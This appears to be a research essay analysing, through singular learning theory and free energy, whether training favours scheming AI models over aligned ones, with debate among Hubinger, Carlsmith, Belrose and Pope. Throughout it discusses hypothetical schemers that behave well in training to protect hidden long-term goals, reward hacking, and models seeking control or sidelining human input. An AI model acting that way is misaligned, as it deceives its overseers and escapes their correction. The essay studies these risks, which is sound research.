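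Suppose the misaligned solution is a shortcut that differs from the specification on one sample in a million and incurs one extra nat of loss on each. The average loss gap is then 10⁻⁶ nats. If the λ gap is 100, Δλ/ΔL is 100 million, and the two regions are equally probable at about 2.1 billion samples.

| Samples | Shortcut's advantage from lower λ (nats) | Its cost from higher loss (nats) | Log-odds for the shortcut |
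|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,382 | 1 | +1,381 |
| 100 million | 1,842 | 100 | +1,742 |
| 1 billion | 2,072 | 1,000 | +1,072 |
| 10 billion | 2,303 | 10,000 | −7,697 |

More data at first makes the shortcut more probable relative to the aligned solution. The shortcut's advantage peaks at about 2,500 of Hubinger's bits, when n equals Δλ/ΔL, which is 100 million samples here. At that point, the data include about a hundred samples on which the shortcut fails. The aligned solution becomes more probable than the shortcut only after roughly 2,100 such samples.

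Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that perfect specification is not enough. Even if aligned behaviour is the only minimum of the population loss, the amount of data the learner needs to favour it over the shortcut depends on how much lower its loss is. With the same λ gap of 100, the learner would still favour the shortcut after a million training examples if the shortcut's loss were less than 0.0014 nats per example higher. With ten trillion tokens, each counted as a separate sample, it would favour the shortcut only if the difference were less than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats per token. The argument is therefore more worrying for small, carefully chosen datasets than for pretraining on a large part of the internet.

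It also suggests that including more of the cases where the shortcut fails would help. If these cases made up one sample in a thousand, the crossover would come at about 1.4 million samples instead of 2.1 billion. This assumes that the λ gap stays at 100, which it may not, because λ also depends on the data.

*Programs as Singularities* (2025) describes the same competition between simple machines that a learner might infer from data. A machine that is wrong in the limit can dominate a correct one at small to moderate n if it fits well on average and has a low λ. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning, replacing loss with regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward. A Bayesian learner may prefer a simpler policy with higher regret, depending on how many trajectories it has seen. The paper links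 this to reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in its reward, and to the kind of failure seen in the coin game. The extension matters because developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues had left this case as a further challenge. In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions help determine its training data, so the samples are not independent.

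### What the formula leaves out

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues derive their condition by assuming that the smaller terms of the two free energies cancel. *Programs as Singularities* warns that the log log n and constant terms may matter a good deal in the choice between programs, and the same is probably true for large networks. A constant term becomes negligible as n goes to infinity, but it can still matter at any n that a developer will reach. In the worked example, a constant difference of 1,742 nats in favour of the aligned region would remove the shortcut's lead at every sample size. In a network with a billion weights, that is less than two millionths of a nat per weight. A constant difference of the opposite sign would prolong the lead. The λ gap and the loss gap are therefore not enough to predict when a real network would cross over, or whether the shortcut would ever be ahead.

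The argument also has to extend from Bayesian learning to gradient descent. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hypothesise that the solutions gradient descent favours change over successive training steps in the same way as those the posterior favours change as n grows. If so, training could favour the misaligned solution for some interval of steps, and a developer who stopped training then would deploy it.

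### Why aligned behaviour might be complex

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues label the simpler of the two regions misaligned. The formula doesn't require this, but they give reasons to expect it. Acting on human values may require accurate representations of many contingent rules, edge cases and subtle moral distinctions, while a heuristic that complies on most training inputs could need far fewer effective parameters. They imagine developers who describe the behaviour they want in a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications that together determine it uniquely. They think it would be surprising if so long a text offered no shortcuts. Compressing a trained model to run on a phone or a robot could favour such heuristics further, because it trades some performance for lower complexity.

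They also worry that real-world data contain deep patterns that we would not want a model to act on. For example, acquiring resources helps with a wide range of goals, so a model might learn to do it whatever its developers intended. A very capable model might also learn that human decisions are comparatively poor, and begin to sideline human input without openly contradicting it. These examples are reasons to expect that training data strongly support some unwanted behaviour, but they do not establish that a model with such behaviour has a lower λ than an aligned one.

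The heuristic in this argument lacks some of the specification's rules, whereas Hubinger's schemer understands the whole specification and follows it in training. The schemer's loss therefore need be no higher than an aligned model's, and the comparison between those two depends on the remaining terms. Kirk's objection does not apply to the heuristic, because the parameters that would have represented the missing rules are free to vary. But the heuristic also has a higher loss, which will outweigh this advantage given enough data. The free-energy argument is therefore most convincing for models that have learned the intended behaviour incompletely, and offers much less support for the claim that training produces models with a secret long-term plan.

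### When the specified goal is the simple one

The specified goal may itself be simple. Carlsmith notes that it might be something like getting gold coins within the current episode, which is no more complex than many of the alternatives. In later work, Hubinger and colleagues suggested that minimising next-token prediction error is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals.

A model might need only a short goal to follow a very long specification. Suppose it has learned the constitution and the thousands of pages well enough to answer questions about them. "Do what these documents require" is then a short addition to what it already knows, much like the aligned goal that Kirk proposed. The length of the documents adds to the model's knowledge rather than its goal, and a shortcut cannot save parameters by omitting knowledge that other parts of training demand. Hubinger's duckling is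 the natural objection, since a goal that points to something can easily pick out the wrong thing. A model might learn to obey whoever sits in a particular chair, or whatever text is stored on a particular computer, and each correction makes the goal more complex. But these corrections could still take far fewer parameters than writing out an entire system of values.

If the aligned solution has both lower λ and lower loss, both terms of the log-odds favour it and there is no crossover. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues do not estimate λ for any aligned or misaligned model. In the one experiment they describe in detail, on transformers trained by Carroll and colleagues, the simpler solution generalises and the more complex one memorises.

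## The view that the learning coefficient is a different kind of simplicity

The two arguments in the previous section use different measures of simplicity. Hubinger uses the length of the code for a model's algorithm, while Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the learning coefficient λ. Carlsmith complains that people discussing simplicity are often vague about which notion they mean. This vagueness matters if λ and program length differ, and Murfet argues in *Simple versus Short* (2024) that they do, describing a setting in which the difference is provable.

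Murfet accepts that a lower learning coefficient λ means a shorter program when the loss near a solution is a sum of squares and the parameters are the symbols of a program. In that case, each symbol the program uses adds 1/2 to λ and the others add nothing. This no longer holds when the loss is flatter than quadratic in some directions, as it often is in neural networks.

In the conversation with Filan, Murfet applied this to Hubinger and to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had written about the Solomonoff distribution, which assigns higher probability to data that shorter programs can generate. Both had used description length to infer what training might produce. Murfet called that inference unjustified but said the worry they drew from it might still be right.

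### Programs with misreadings

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer. It moves along a tape one square at a time and follows a table of rules. Each rule applies to one combination of tape symbol and internal state, and specifies a symbol to write, a new state and a direction to move. A universal Turing machine has another machine's table written on one of its tapes and carries out the rules in it.

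A table of rules is discrete, but λ requires parameters that vary continuously. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani get continuous parameters by giving each table entry a probability distribution over its possible values. The universal machine draws a fresh value from this distribution each time it reads the entry. For example, an entry that was always "right" might now be read as "right" with probability 0.99 and "left" with probability 0.01. A table of such probabilities is called a noisy code. Ordinary programs are the corners of the space of noisy codes, where every probability is 0 or 1.

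The learner sees inputs with their correct answers, accept or reject, and has to infer a program. Every candidate runs for the same fixed number of steps, and its final state is its answer. A noisy code gives each answer some probability, and these probabilities determine its loss. A program that is right on every input is at a minimum of that loss. The construction also adds a tiny amount of noise to the answers themselves, so the excess loss near a correct program is, within constant factors, the average over inputs of the squared probability of a wrong answer.

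That probability records how misreadings spread through the computation. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the probabilities of particular misreadings, such as "left" for "right" in one entry. Let gᵢ(x) be the number of readings at which misreading i, happening once and alone, would change the answer on input x. To lowest order, the excess loss is then the average over inputs of

(g₁(x)w₁ + g₂(x)w₂ + ...)²

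If the machine never reads an entry, the corresponding g is zero and the loss does not constrain w. The higher-order terms count combinations of two or more misreadings.

The noisy machine recomputes an intermediate result, such as a symbol it wrote two steps earlier, from fresh readings each time it uses that result. In a real faulty computer, a wrong symbol in memory would instead affect every later step that used it.

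### What a tolerated misreading costs

Suppose the machine can misread only one entry, with probability w. If a single misreading can change the answer, the probability of a wrong answer is proportional to w, and the excess loss is proportional to w². This gives λ = 1/2, which is what one parameter contributes in a regular model.

Now suppose the program still gives the right answer after up to s misreadings of that entry in one run. A wrong answer then requires at least s + 1 misreadings, which has probability of order w^(s+1) or smaller. The excess loss is the square of that probability, so by the volume law λ is at most 1/(2(s+1)).

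*Simple versus Short* proves that λ is at most 1/(s+2), but its calculation gives the stronger bound 1/(2(s+1)). Each coefficient in its expansion of the loss is a sum of products of two derivatives, and both derivatives are zero up to order s. The first term that can be nonzero therefore has order 2(s+1), but the note stops at order s+2. *Programs as Singularities* proves the stronger bound for several misreadings at once. If a program corrects every combination of up to C misreadings from a set of k, λ is at most k/(2(C+1)).

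The last two columns of the table give the largest w that keeps the excess loss below one millionth, and the number of bits needed to specify w that precisely. Both are calculated for an excess loss of exactly w^(2s+2).

| Misreadings tolerated (s) | Bound in the 2024 note | Sharper bound | Largest w | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.03 | 5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
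| 3 | 1/5 | 1/8 | 0.18 | 2.5 |

This result is connected to the two-part code for singular models, which describes a point in parameter space only as precisely as the data require. A robust entry needs less precision, so its codeword is shorter, even though the program's text stays the same length. Murfet told Filan that λ is "not even like description length", which is too strong given the code that Urdshals and colleagues later constructed. But λ still differs from program length. In a later comment, Murfet describes the LLC of a neural network as only a lower bound on that length.

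λ is not always the sum of the contributions from separate entries. Suppose a program tolerates two misreadings of either of two entries, but fails if it misreads each of them once. Adding the separate bounds gives 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3, but the combined failure dominates, so λ is 1/2. The theorem therefore requires the program to correct combinations of misreadings across entries.

No program can correct every misreading, because the machine's last step is to enter the state that serves as its answer, and no later step can correct a mistake in that one. Murfet and Troiani therefore prove their bound only for a chosen set of misreadings, holding the rest of the table fixed. Their result does not bound λ in the full space of noisy codes.

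### Equal length, different probability

All programs in this construction share the same symbols and states, so their tables have the same number of entries. Two programs that are right on every input also have the same loss on every dataset, so to leading order only λ can distinguish them. Suppose only one entry can vary. A program that fails after a single misreading of that entry has a λ of 1/2, while one that tolerates a single misreading has a λ of at most 1/4. After a million samples, the posterior puts about 32 or more times as much weight near the second program as near the first, apart from a constant factor. Murfet and Troiani use "structural Bayesianism" for the view that the posterior can depend on how a program computes its answers as well as on what the answers are.

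They work through a program that accepts strings of As and Bs containing at least one A. It starts in the reject state and moves right past each B. When it finds an A, it enters the accept state and stays there. With three symbols (A, B and blank) and two states, the program's table has six rules and 30 possible misreadings. They ran the program for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters and found that 24 of the 30 never change an answer when they occur alone.

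Two of these misreadings together can change an answer. On the input A, the machine might wrongly write a B over the A, then misread the rule for a B and reject. If only those 24 misreadings can occur, the program corrects any single one, and λ is at most 6. If each could change some answer by itself, λ would be 12. At a million samples, a difference of 6 in λ changes the free energy by about 83 nats.

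The example is weaker evidence of error correction than these numbers suggest. Most of the 24 misreadings are harmless because nothing later depends on the entry, and the program does not repair anything. With six inputs, the quadratic part of the loss is a sum of six squares, so no program could have more than six directions in which the loss curves to second order. This program has four out of 30, which *Programs as Singularities* calls remarkable. Two of the flat directions require negative probabilities, so no noisy code lies along them. The paper compares a second program for the same task, but only in one entry, where both programs have λ = 1/2. The claim that matching programs can differ relies on the general bound, with no worked example of such a pair.

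The geometry also depends on the universal machine. Murfet and Troiani describe one that recognises part of a program and looks up the result in a built-in table. Misreadings in that part would have no effect, so λ would no longer reflect how the part works. Changing the universal machine also changes program length, but by at most a constant that is the same for all programs, and no comparable guarantee exists for λ in this setting.

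### Buying robustness with running time

John von Neumann showed in the 1950s that unreliable components can compute reliably if they repeat each step and take a majority vote. Similarly, a program that runs three times and takes a majority vote can tolerate one misreading, because each misreading can spoil only one run. With 2k + 1 runs, it can tolerate k misreadings. The program's text need not grow much, because the machine rereads the same table for each run. The extra running time adds nothing to λ, as long as the program finishes within the fixed number of steps.

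Suppose a program has 100 entries, each with one possible misreading that would change an answer, so λ = 50. Adding code to run the program several times and vote on the answer takes another 20 entries, where any misreading would change an answer. With three runs, λ is 100/4 + 20/2 = 35, and with five it is about 27. The five-run version is 20% longer than the original and more than five times slower, but its λ is little more than half as large. Bayesian learning would eventually favour it, although an argument from program length would favour the original.

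If the voting took 60 entries, three runs would give λ = 55 and the repetition would be counterproductive. *Programs as Singularities* likewise says that simple voting may help when the voting mechanism is protected from errors, and that whether such a change lowers λ depends on which errors can occur.

### What tolerance for error could mean for goals

These theorems concern noisy Turing machines and do not apply to transformers. The noisy machine draws a new reading at every use, whereas a change to a network's weight stays the same however often the network uses it. This difference matters especially for voting, because repeated runs of the network would all share the error. According to *Simple versus Short*, it is unknown whether neural network training favors error correction at all, so the implications for goals are inferences about what would follow if it did.

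Simplicity arguments compare goals by how briefly they can be stated. A comparison by λ would instead depend on how precisely a model's parameters must be set for it to behave well in training. A goal that is short to state might produce good behaviour only through a computation that small parameter changes would disrupt. A collection of overlapping habits would take much longer to state, but could keep working after damage to any one of them.

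This could count against a schemer, which, as Carlsmith points out, has to do extra reasoning. If a small error anywhere in that chain of reasoning changed what the model did in training, every parameter in it would add to λ. A model with the intended values needs no such chain, and its values may back each other up. For example, it might refuse to fake a test result both out of honesty and out of concern for the person relying on the result.

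A schemer's specific goal makes almost no difference in training. A schemer whose goal is gold coins has the same reason to behave well as one whose goal is silver coins. The parameters that distinguish these goals are free to vary, so they add nothing to the learning coefficient λ. The parameters that hold an aligned model's goal do affect its behaviour, and each can add up to 1/2 to λ. This difference would favour schemers as a class, but it would remove the pressure towards the simplest scheming goal. If the gold coin and hydrogen goals lie in the same flat region, a low λ gives no reason to expect a model trained on coins to end up with hydrogen as its goal, which was the prediction that Carlsmith doubted.

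Planning can also correct errors, because a model that aims at an outcome can try another route when the first one fails. *Simple versus Short* suggests that agents trained by reinforcement learning might take control of their environment because this lets them use simpler policies. A robot that clears the floor before carrying a tray doesn't have to place its feet so precisely. Murfet told Filan that agents might similarly make their environment safe for their own mistakes, but called this speculation. The argument suggests that a model might seek control even if its goal is harmless. It doesn't favour schemers over aligned models, since any capable planner could benefit in this way.

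The freedom in a schemer's goal is the most direct of these effects, because it follows from how λ counts parameters. But the effect may be small. If a goal is only a pointer to a concept the model already has, few parameters distinguish one goal from another, so the freedom would lower λ only slightly. The schemer's extra reasoning could easily raise λ by more, though nobody has measured either change.

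### Backup heads in transformers

Experiments that delete attention heads provide the best candidate for error correction in real networks. Many of these experiments use sentences such as "When Ana and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to", which the model should complete with "Ana". In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, a few heads copy the right name. When researchers delete those heads, other heads do much of the copying instead.

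Murfet suggested that Bayesian learning favours this self-repair. A network with self-repair should be less sensitive to small changes in its weights, which would lower its LLC and therefore its free energy. Murfet called this "just intuition", said that nobody had tested it, and proposed no mechanism for how self-repair develops.

Self-repair could also have a more ordinary cause in dropout, a training method that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network. But *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that deleting one attention layer causes another to compensate even in models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of one head grew during fine-tuning on the names task. It suggests dropout and a growing number of backup heads as causes, but does not settle the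 question.

Self-repair may not lower the LLC even where it is real. The LLC describes how the loss behaves under arbitrarily small changes in the weights, and deleting a head is a large change. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that the eight documented backup heads in GPT-2 small rank near the bottom in importance when heads are deleted one at a time from the intact model, but near the top once the three main heads are gone. A backup that does nothing until the main head is gone would leave the loss as steep around the trained weights as it would be without the backup.

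*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) questions whether some of this is repair. It finds that some heads already offset the output of others in the intact model, so deleting a head also removes the output that another head was offsetting. If the second head cancels a fixed share of the first head's output, a 10% error in that output leaves a 10% error in the remainder, and the network has not corrected it.

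Partial repair raises a further difficulty because it lowers the free energy without lowering the LLC. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured heads in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model over a million tokens of text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete. Suppose a backup makes up for 70% of any small change in the main head's output. The loss then rises only 9% as steeply, but still quadratically, so that direction still adds 1/2 to the LLC. The range of good weights is 3.3 times as wide, which lowers the free energy by 1.2 nats regardless of the amount of data. To lower the LLC, the backup would have to cancel small changes completely to first order.

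An estimate of the LLC might fall anyway, because samplers with a strong pull undercount shallow directions. Murfet describes a version of the LLC computed by varying only chosen weights, such as those of a single head. Researchers could use it to compare heads that have backups with equally important heads that don't. They could then repeat the comparison with a weaker pull to see whether any difference remains.

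## The view that simplicity tells us little about goals

The difference between λ and program length matters for safety only if at least one of them helps predict which goals a network learns. Carlsmith thinks that schemers can probably have simpler goals than other models, but that the difference may be tiny. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject simplicity arguments for scheming altogether.

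### What "simple" can mean

Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of a program for the network's algorithm, and that length depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes every length by at most a constant, but Carlsmith doubts that the constant is always negligible. It may not be negligible when comparing goals, because if two goals differ by a few dozen bits, a program that translates between two languages could easily be longer than that difference.

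Carlsmith prefers to measure an algorithm's simplicity by how many parameters the network uses for it. This measure is vaguer, but it needs no translation, and it gives a reason for training to favour simplicity, because a simpler algorithm leaves more parameters free for other computations that earn reward.

People also call a hypothesis simple when they mean only that its prior probability is high. Suppose a town has a thousand equally likely murder suspects, half of them men. "The murderer is a man" takes one bit of evidence to establish, and "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" takes more. Carlsmith calls this trivial simplicity, because simpler hypotheses are then more probable by definition. Occam's razor, by contrast, is the substantive claim that hypotheses that are simpler by some independent measure are more probable.

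Carlsmith suspects that the Levin bound, a theorem that appears to link a function's probability to its simplicity, is nearly trivial. The theorem limits the probability that randomly chosen parameters compute a function f to about 2 to the power −K(f), up to a constant factor, where K(f) is the program length of f. It holds for every distribution over parameters. Once the distribution is given, any function that occupies a large share of it has a short code because of that share. Carlsmith finds experiments that Mingard discusses more informative, because they measure simplicity independently, with a practical compression method. In those experiments, random networks computed simple functions more often than complex ones.

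These results concern functions and may not apply to goals. A preference for simple functions could help networks because patterns in the world tend to be simple. But unless some form of moral realism is true, there is no true goal for a model to learn, so a preference for simple goals would not help it in the same way.

### How much a simple goal could save

To estimate how much difference a simpler goal could make, Carlsmith assumes that a model with a trillion parameters represents at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty and uses at most 1% of its parameters for them. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters. A schemer whose goal took a single parameter would save 999,999 of them, about a millionth of the model's capacity.

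Even this is too high, because every model has to represent honesty, so a schemer can save only on the pointer to its goal. Suppose the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a quadrillion, that could serve as goals. Giving each its own label takes 50 bits, so an efficient code needs no more than that on average. If the simplest non-scheming goal has a pointer of average length, and each bit takes one parameter, a schemer saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model's capacity.

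The number of concepts hardly affects this result, since a thousand times as many would add only ten bits. The result depends much more on the assumption that one pointer is enough. An aligned goal might combine many concepts and list exceptions, and a goal with a thousand pointers would take 50,000 bits. Even a small share of capacity could make a large difference to the posterior, which is covered in a later section.

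Carlsmith's other test is the prediction that a model trained on gold coins could end up wanting hydrogen. In common stories about scheming, the model ends up wanting something closer to its training, such as gold things forever. Carlsmith adds that human goals relate to reproductive success in ways we can understand, so the hydrogen prediction fits poorly with the usual analogy between training and evolution.

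Strong selection for simple goals would also weaken the motive for scheming. A schemer behaves well partly to stop training from changing its goal. If training will simplify the goal anyway, a model that wants gold gains nothing by behaving well. Hubinger answers that the model might still behave well in case its goal is the one that training favours. Carlsmith replies that a model which can tell that its goal is not the simplest has no reason to expect this.

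### The parallel with overfitting

Belrose and Pope mainly attack a related argument. According to this argument, many different goals would give a model a reason to scheme, while a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training. On this view, there are "more" schemers, so we should expect training to produce one. Belrose and Pope answer with a parallel argument about overfitting. Many functions fit the training data but fail on new data, and few generalise, so by the same reasoning training should produce networks that overfit.

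Their example is a network that other researchers trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that answer all 992 problems correctly has about 430 million digits, and the share of them that get at least half of the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Yet trained networks do generalise, and wider networks, which can represent more functions, usually generalise better.

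A network can learn the bad functions. Goldstein and colleagues produced "poisoned" networks by adding a term to the loss that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of examples. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. They usually lay close in parameter space to the networks that ordinary training finds.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when nothing favours one over another. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3 if the chord joins two random points on the circle, 1/2 if it crosses a radius at right angles at a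 random point, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point in the disc, so the question has no answer until someone specifies how to draw the chord. Similarly, the share of possible models that scheme depends on whether one counts goals, behaviours or settings of the weights.

Carlsmith replied in the comments with a looser version of the argument. Suppose a city has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, and Bob ate out on Saturday. Bob did not choose at random, but without knowing his tastes, it would be strange to be confident that the restaurant was not Chinese. By the same reasoning, it was sensible to take overfitting seriously before anyone had tested whether networks overfit. Networks do generalise, which shows that training favours some functions over others, but this is reassuring about scheming only if one can identify the bias and show that it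 also disfavours schemers. The obvious candidate is a bias towards simple functions, which leads back to the simplicity argument.

Belrose and Pope try to counter that argument with a second parallel. They argue that an overfitted network can output a constant for every input outside its training set, which is simpler than adding, so a preference for simplicity should also predict overfitting. Carlsmith answers that a function that fits the training data and then switches to a constant does not seem simple. The addition example supports this. Storing 992 sums takes about 14,000 bits, even before recording which problems they answer, while a program that adds two numbers can be much shorter.

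Belrose and Pope also offer some direct evidence about what training is likely to produce. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could succeed. Deep networks also behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning hard to implement. This second point is now much weaker because, as one commenter noted, language models can write out their reasoning over many steps. Carlsmith considers evidence of this kind more promising than a debate about indifference, and agrees that it could quickly outweigh any counting argument. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting the counting argument cannot justify so low a figure without strong evidence about training itself.

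### Counting programs or weights instead of functions

In a comment on the essay, Hubinger replied that it counts the wrong things. Suppose a computer reads an endless string of random bits as its program. If a rule for addition takes n bits, every string that starts with those bits computes addition, and these strings are a fraction 2^−n of the total. A program that memorises answers needs many more fixed bits, so its fraction is smaller. Counted this way, simple rules that generalise are the most common solutions, and the parallel with overfitting fails.

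Hubinger then applies the same count to goals. Suppose the simplest aligned goal takes 30 bits. Making a goal long-term takes 20 bits, and picking out a particular long-term goal takes another 15. A complete scheming goal then takes 35 bits, five more than the aligned goal. But every way of filling in the last 15 bits gives a schemer, so schemers as a group have a share of 2⁻²⁰, about a thousand times the aligned goal's 2⁻³⁰. This assumes there is only one non-scheming goal. Another commenter pointed out that many goals might track reward closely enough to pass training without leading to scheming, and Hubinger agreed.

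Belrose objected that a count which gives short programs exponentially more weight is not indifferent, and that results about idealised computers need not apply to neural networks. Hubinger said that the bit strings were meant to expose the mistake in counting functions, and that it would be fine to count over a network's actual parameters, but added, "I don't think we understand it well enough to do so effectively". The two nearly agree on what to measure, since Belrose's preferred measure is the distribution from which engineers draw a network's starting weights.

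Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate that quantity in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They move a trained network's weights in random directions and record how far the weights can move in each direction before the network's predictions diverge from the original's by an average of 0.01 nats. They use these distances to calculate the probability that randomly drawn starting weights would land in the region around the trained weights where the divergence stays below that threshold. The negative logarithm of that probability is a description length for the network.

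For a Pythia model with 31 million parameters, the probability is about one in 10 to the power 360 million. That is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits needed to store a weight in single precision. The method tends to underestimate the volume, because a few very long directions can account for most of it and random sampling rarely finds them. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flatter directions more often, but say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true volume.

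They also compared a normal image classifier with a poisoned one. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, but its volume dropped below the normal network's at around 30,000 steps, when its performance on new images also fell well behind. This is what we would expect if bad functions are numerous but each takes up little of the parameter space. It doesn't settle the overfitting argument, which is about the combined volume of all bad functions, or their number times their average volume. The experiment measured only the region around one network of each kind.

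The result also supports volume as a measure more directly than it supports λ. In these experiments, the volume shrank with the tolerance at a rate consistent with an exponent of d/2, the value for a regular model with d parameters, so the two networks differed in the constant factor of the volume law. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that their cost function, or the way their distribution cuts off very flat directions, hides the lower exponents that LLC estimates find.

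### Whether networks have a place for goals

Hubinger's division of a model into parts, like Carlsmith's pointers, assumes that a goal can change while the rest of the model stays the same. Belrose and Pope think training is unlikely to produce such a "goal slot", because a system that can pursue any goal has to keep information that is useless for its current one and can't take shortcuts suited to a single task. Networks trained as a whole for one task usually do better than networks assembled from reusable parts.

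Even an explicit objective may not describe what a system does. Belrose and Pope imagine hospital software in which a language model proposes plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With more plans to choose from, the software would probably pick odd ones that exploit the classifier's errors, such as cleaning the operating room forever. It would not start blackmailing administrators into cancelling surgery. Belrose and Pope therefore treat a goal as a convenient summary of behaviour.

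Carlsmith objects that explicit goals do explain some behaviour. A person buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there and know the flight will take them. A model that plans in this way has a goal in much the same sense. The alignment researcher John Wentworth notes that evolution also shaped whole organisms, yet they turned out very modular. Wentworth thinks a sound version of the counting argument exists and relies on compression or singular learning theory. In that version, one general search procedure might replace many separate solutions, for the same reason that networks learn general rules. But Wentworth doubts, with low confidence, that such a procedure saves anything in current architectures.

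### Which objections apply to free energy

Defining simplicity by free energy answers several of these objections. The architecture and the prior determine the code, so nobody has to choose a programming language. Solutions count in proportion to their volume, so the number of functions that overfit does not matter by itself. Bertrand's paradox is also less of a problem, because λ does not depend on the coordinates or on the exact shape of a positive prior. People who spread probability differently over the same weights can therefore agree on λ, although they may disagree about the bounded term. The hydrogen test was also aimed at program length and has little force against λ, which need not favour the simplest scheming goal over the others.

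Carlsmith's warning about trivial simplicity applies even more strongly to free energy. A region with low free energy has high posterior probability by definition, so calling schemers simple in this sense only restates the claim that a Bayesian learner would favour them. Belrose and Pope make the same complaint about description length. If an efficient code gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, "simple" just means "likely", and intuitions about which goals sound simple are no longer evidence. The claim that schemers are simple is informative only if someone can estimate their loss and volume without first assuming that training favours them, and the length of an English phrase such as "maximise hydrogen" does not provide that estimate.

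Carlsmith's size estimates still have some force. If both models need the concept of honesty, the weights that store it add about the same amount to each free energy and nearly cancel. But a bit and a parameter can add different amounts to free energy. Choosing among a fixed set of pointers adds a fixed number of bits, while a continuous weight that affects behaviour in training can add up to ½ log n, which grows with the data.

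Free energy can be compared between any regions of weights, so it does not require a goal slot. Applying it to goals, however, requires identifying which regions contain schemers. If goals are summaries of behaviour, those regions differ from others in how their networks behave outside training, which the training loss does not measure. Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates will eventually help detect scheming. A test like the one with the poisoned classifier would need two networks that behave alike in training but have different goals, and a way to estimate how many other regions of each kind there are.

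## How far the learning coefficient agrees with program length

Simplicity arguments were originally based on program length. They would carry over to Bayesian learning in networks if solutions with short programs reliably had low free energy. So far, researchers have proved only the converse, that if a network has low free energy on some data, a universal computer can also encode those data briefly.

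### Program length and the Solomonoff distribution

The program length of a string is the number of bits in the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer print it. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, while a string recording a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than a million bits. The program length K(f) of a function f is the length of the shortest program that computes f on every input. No algorithm can find program lengths in general, because some candidate programs run forever and no algorithm can identify all the ones that do.

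Program lengths on two universal computers differ by at most a constant, but Sterkenburg (2026) warns in *Solomonoff Induction* that this guarantees little about any particular string. If the two computers are fixed in advance, the difference per symbol shrinks to zero as the string grows. But someone who sees the string first can choose two computers whose program lengths for it differ by any amount.

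To define the Solomonoff distribution, imagine feeding random bits to the universal computer. The probability M(z) of a string z is the chance that the output begins with z:

M(z) = sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with z

The sum M(z) includes only programs whose bits the computer has all read by the time it finishes printing z. A 20-bit program adds about one in a million to the probability M(z), and shorter programs add more, so strings with short programs are relatively likely. The code length −log₂ M(z), in bits, is at most the length of the shortest program for z.

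Troiani and Murfet point out that some of the programs in the sum are samplers, which use the random bits after their own code to make random choices. Suppose a sampler T has a code of ℓ bits and prints z with probability P(z). The random bits begin with T's code with probability 2^(−ℓ), so M(z) is at least 2^(−ℓ) · P(z). The Solomonoff code is therefore never more than ℓ bits longer than the code based on T, a property called dominance.

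Sterkenburg argues that the Solomonoff distribution predicts well because of dominance, and that it is unclear what a preference for short programs adds. One can define the same family of distributions without mentioning program length, as weighted averages over a large class of distributions. This matters here because the main theorem connecting M to free energy relies on dominance.

### Skalse's objection

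Program length is a property of a function, up to the choice of computer, whereas the learning coefficient λ also depends on the architecture. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, calls it a type error to say that a function has a low learning coefficient, because the same function can have a high λ in one architecture and a low one in another. Skalse concludes that an architecture could satisfy every assumption of singular learning theory and still generalise badly.

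Skalse's example is a model that fits polynomials up to degree four. It has 15 parameters, and each coefficient is a product of some of them, from one parameter for the x⁴ coefficient to five for the constant term. The constant function 1 and x⁴ both fit the only training point, x = 1, y = 1. Skalse says that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient, λ, because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged, although the constant function seems simpler.

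This preference is in the right direction, but it comes from the multiplicity m rather than λ. When the data are sufficient to determine all five coefficients, each product of parameters that must equal 0 or 1 adds 1/2 to λ, however many factors it has, so every polynomial in the model has λ = 5/2. The multiplicity is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant. By Watanabe's formula, x⁴ therefore has a free energy lower by 4 log log n, or about 10.5 nats at a million samples.

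Singular learning theory allows models in which the less simple function has the lower λ, and such models are easy to build. For example, a model with a single weight w could compute (1 − w³)x. At w = 1 it gives the zero function, and the loss is quadratic around that point, so λ = 1/2. At w = 0 it gives the line y = x, and the loss is flatter around that point because w is cubed, so λ = 1/6.

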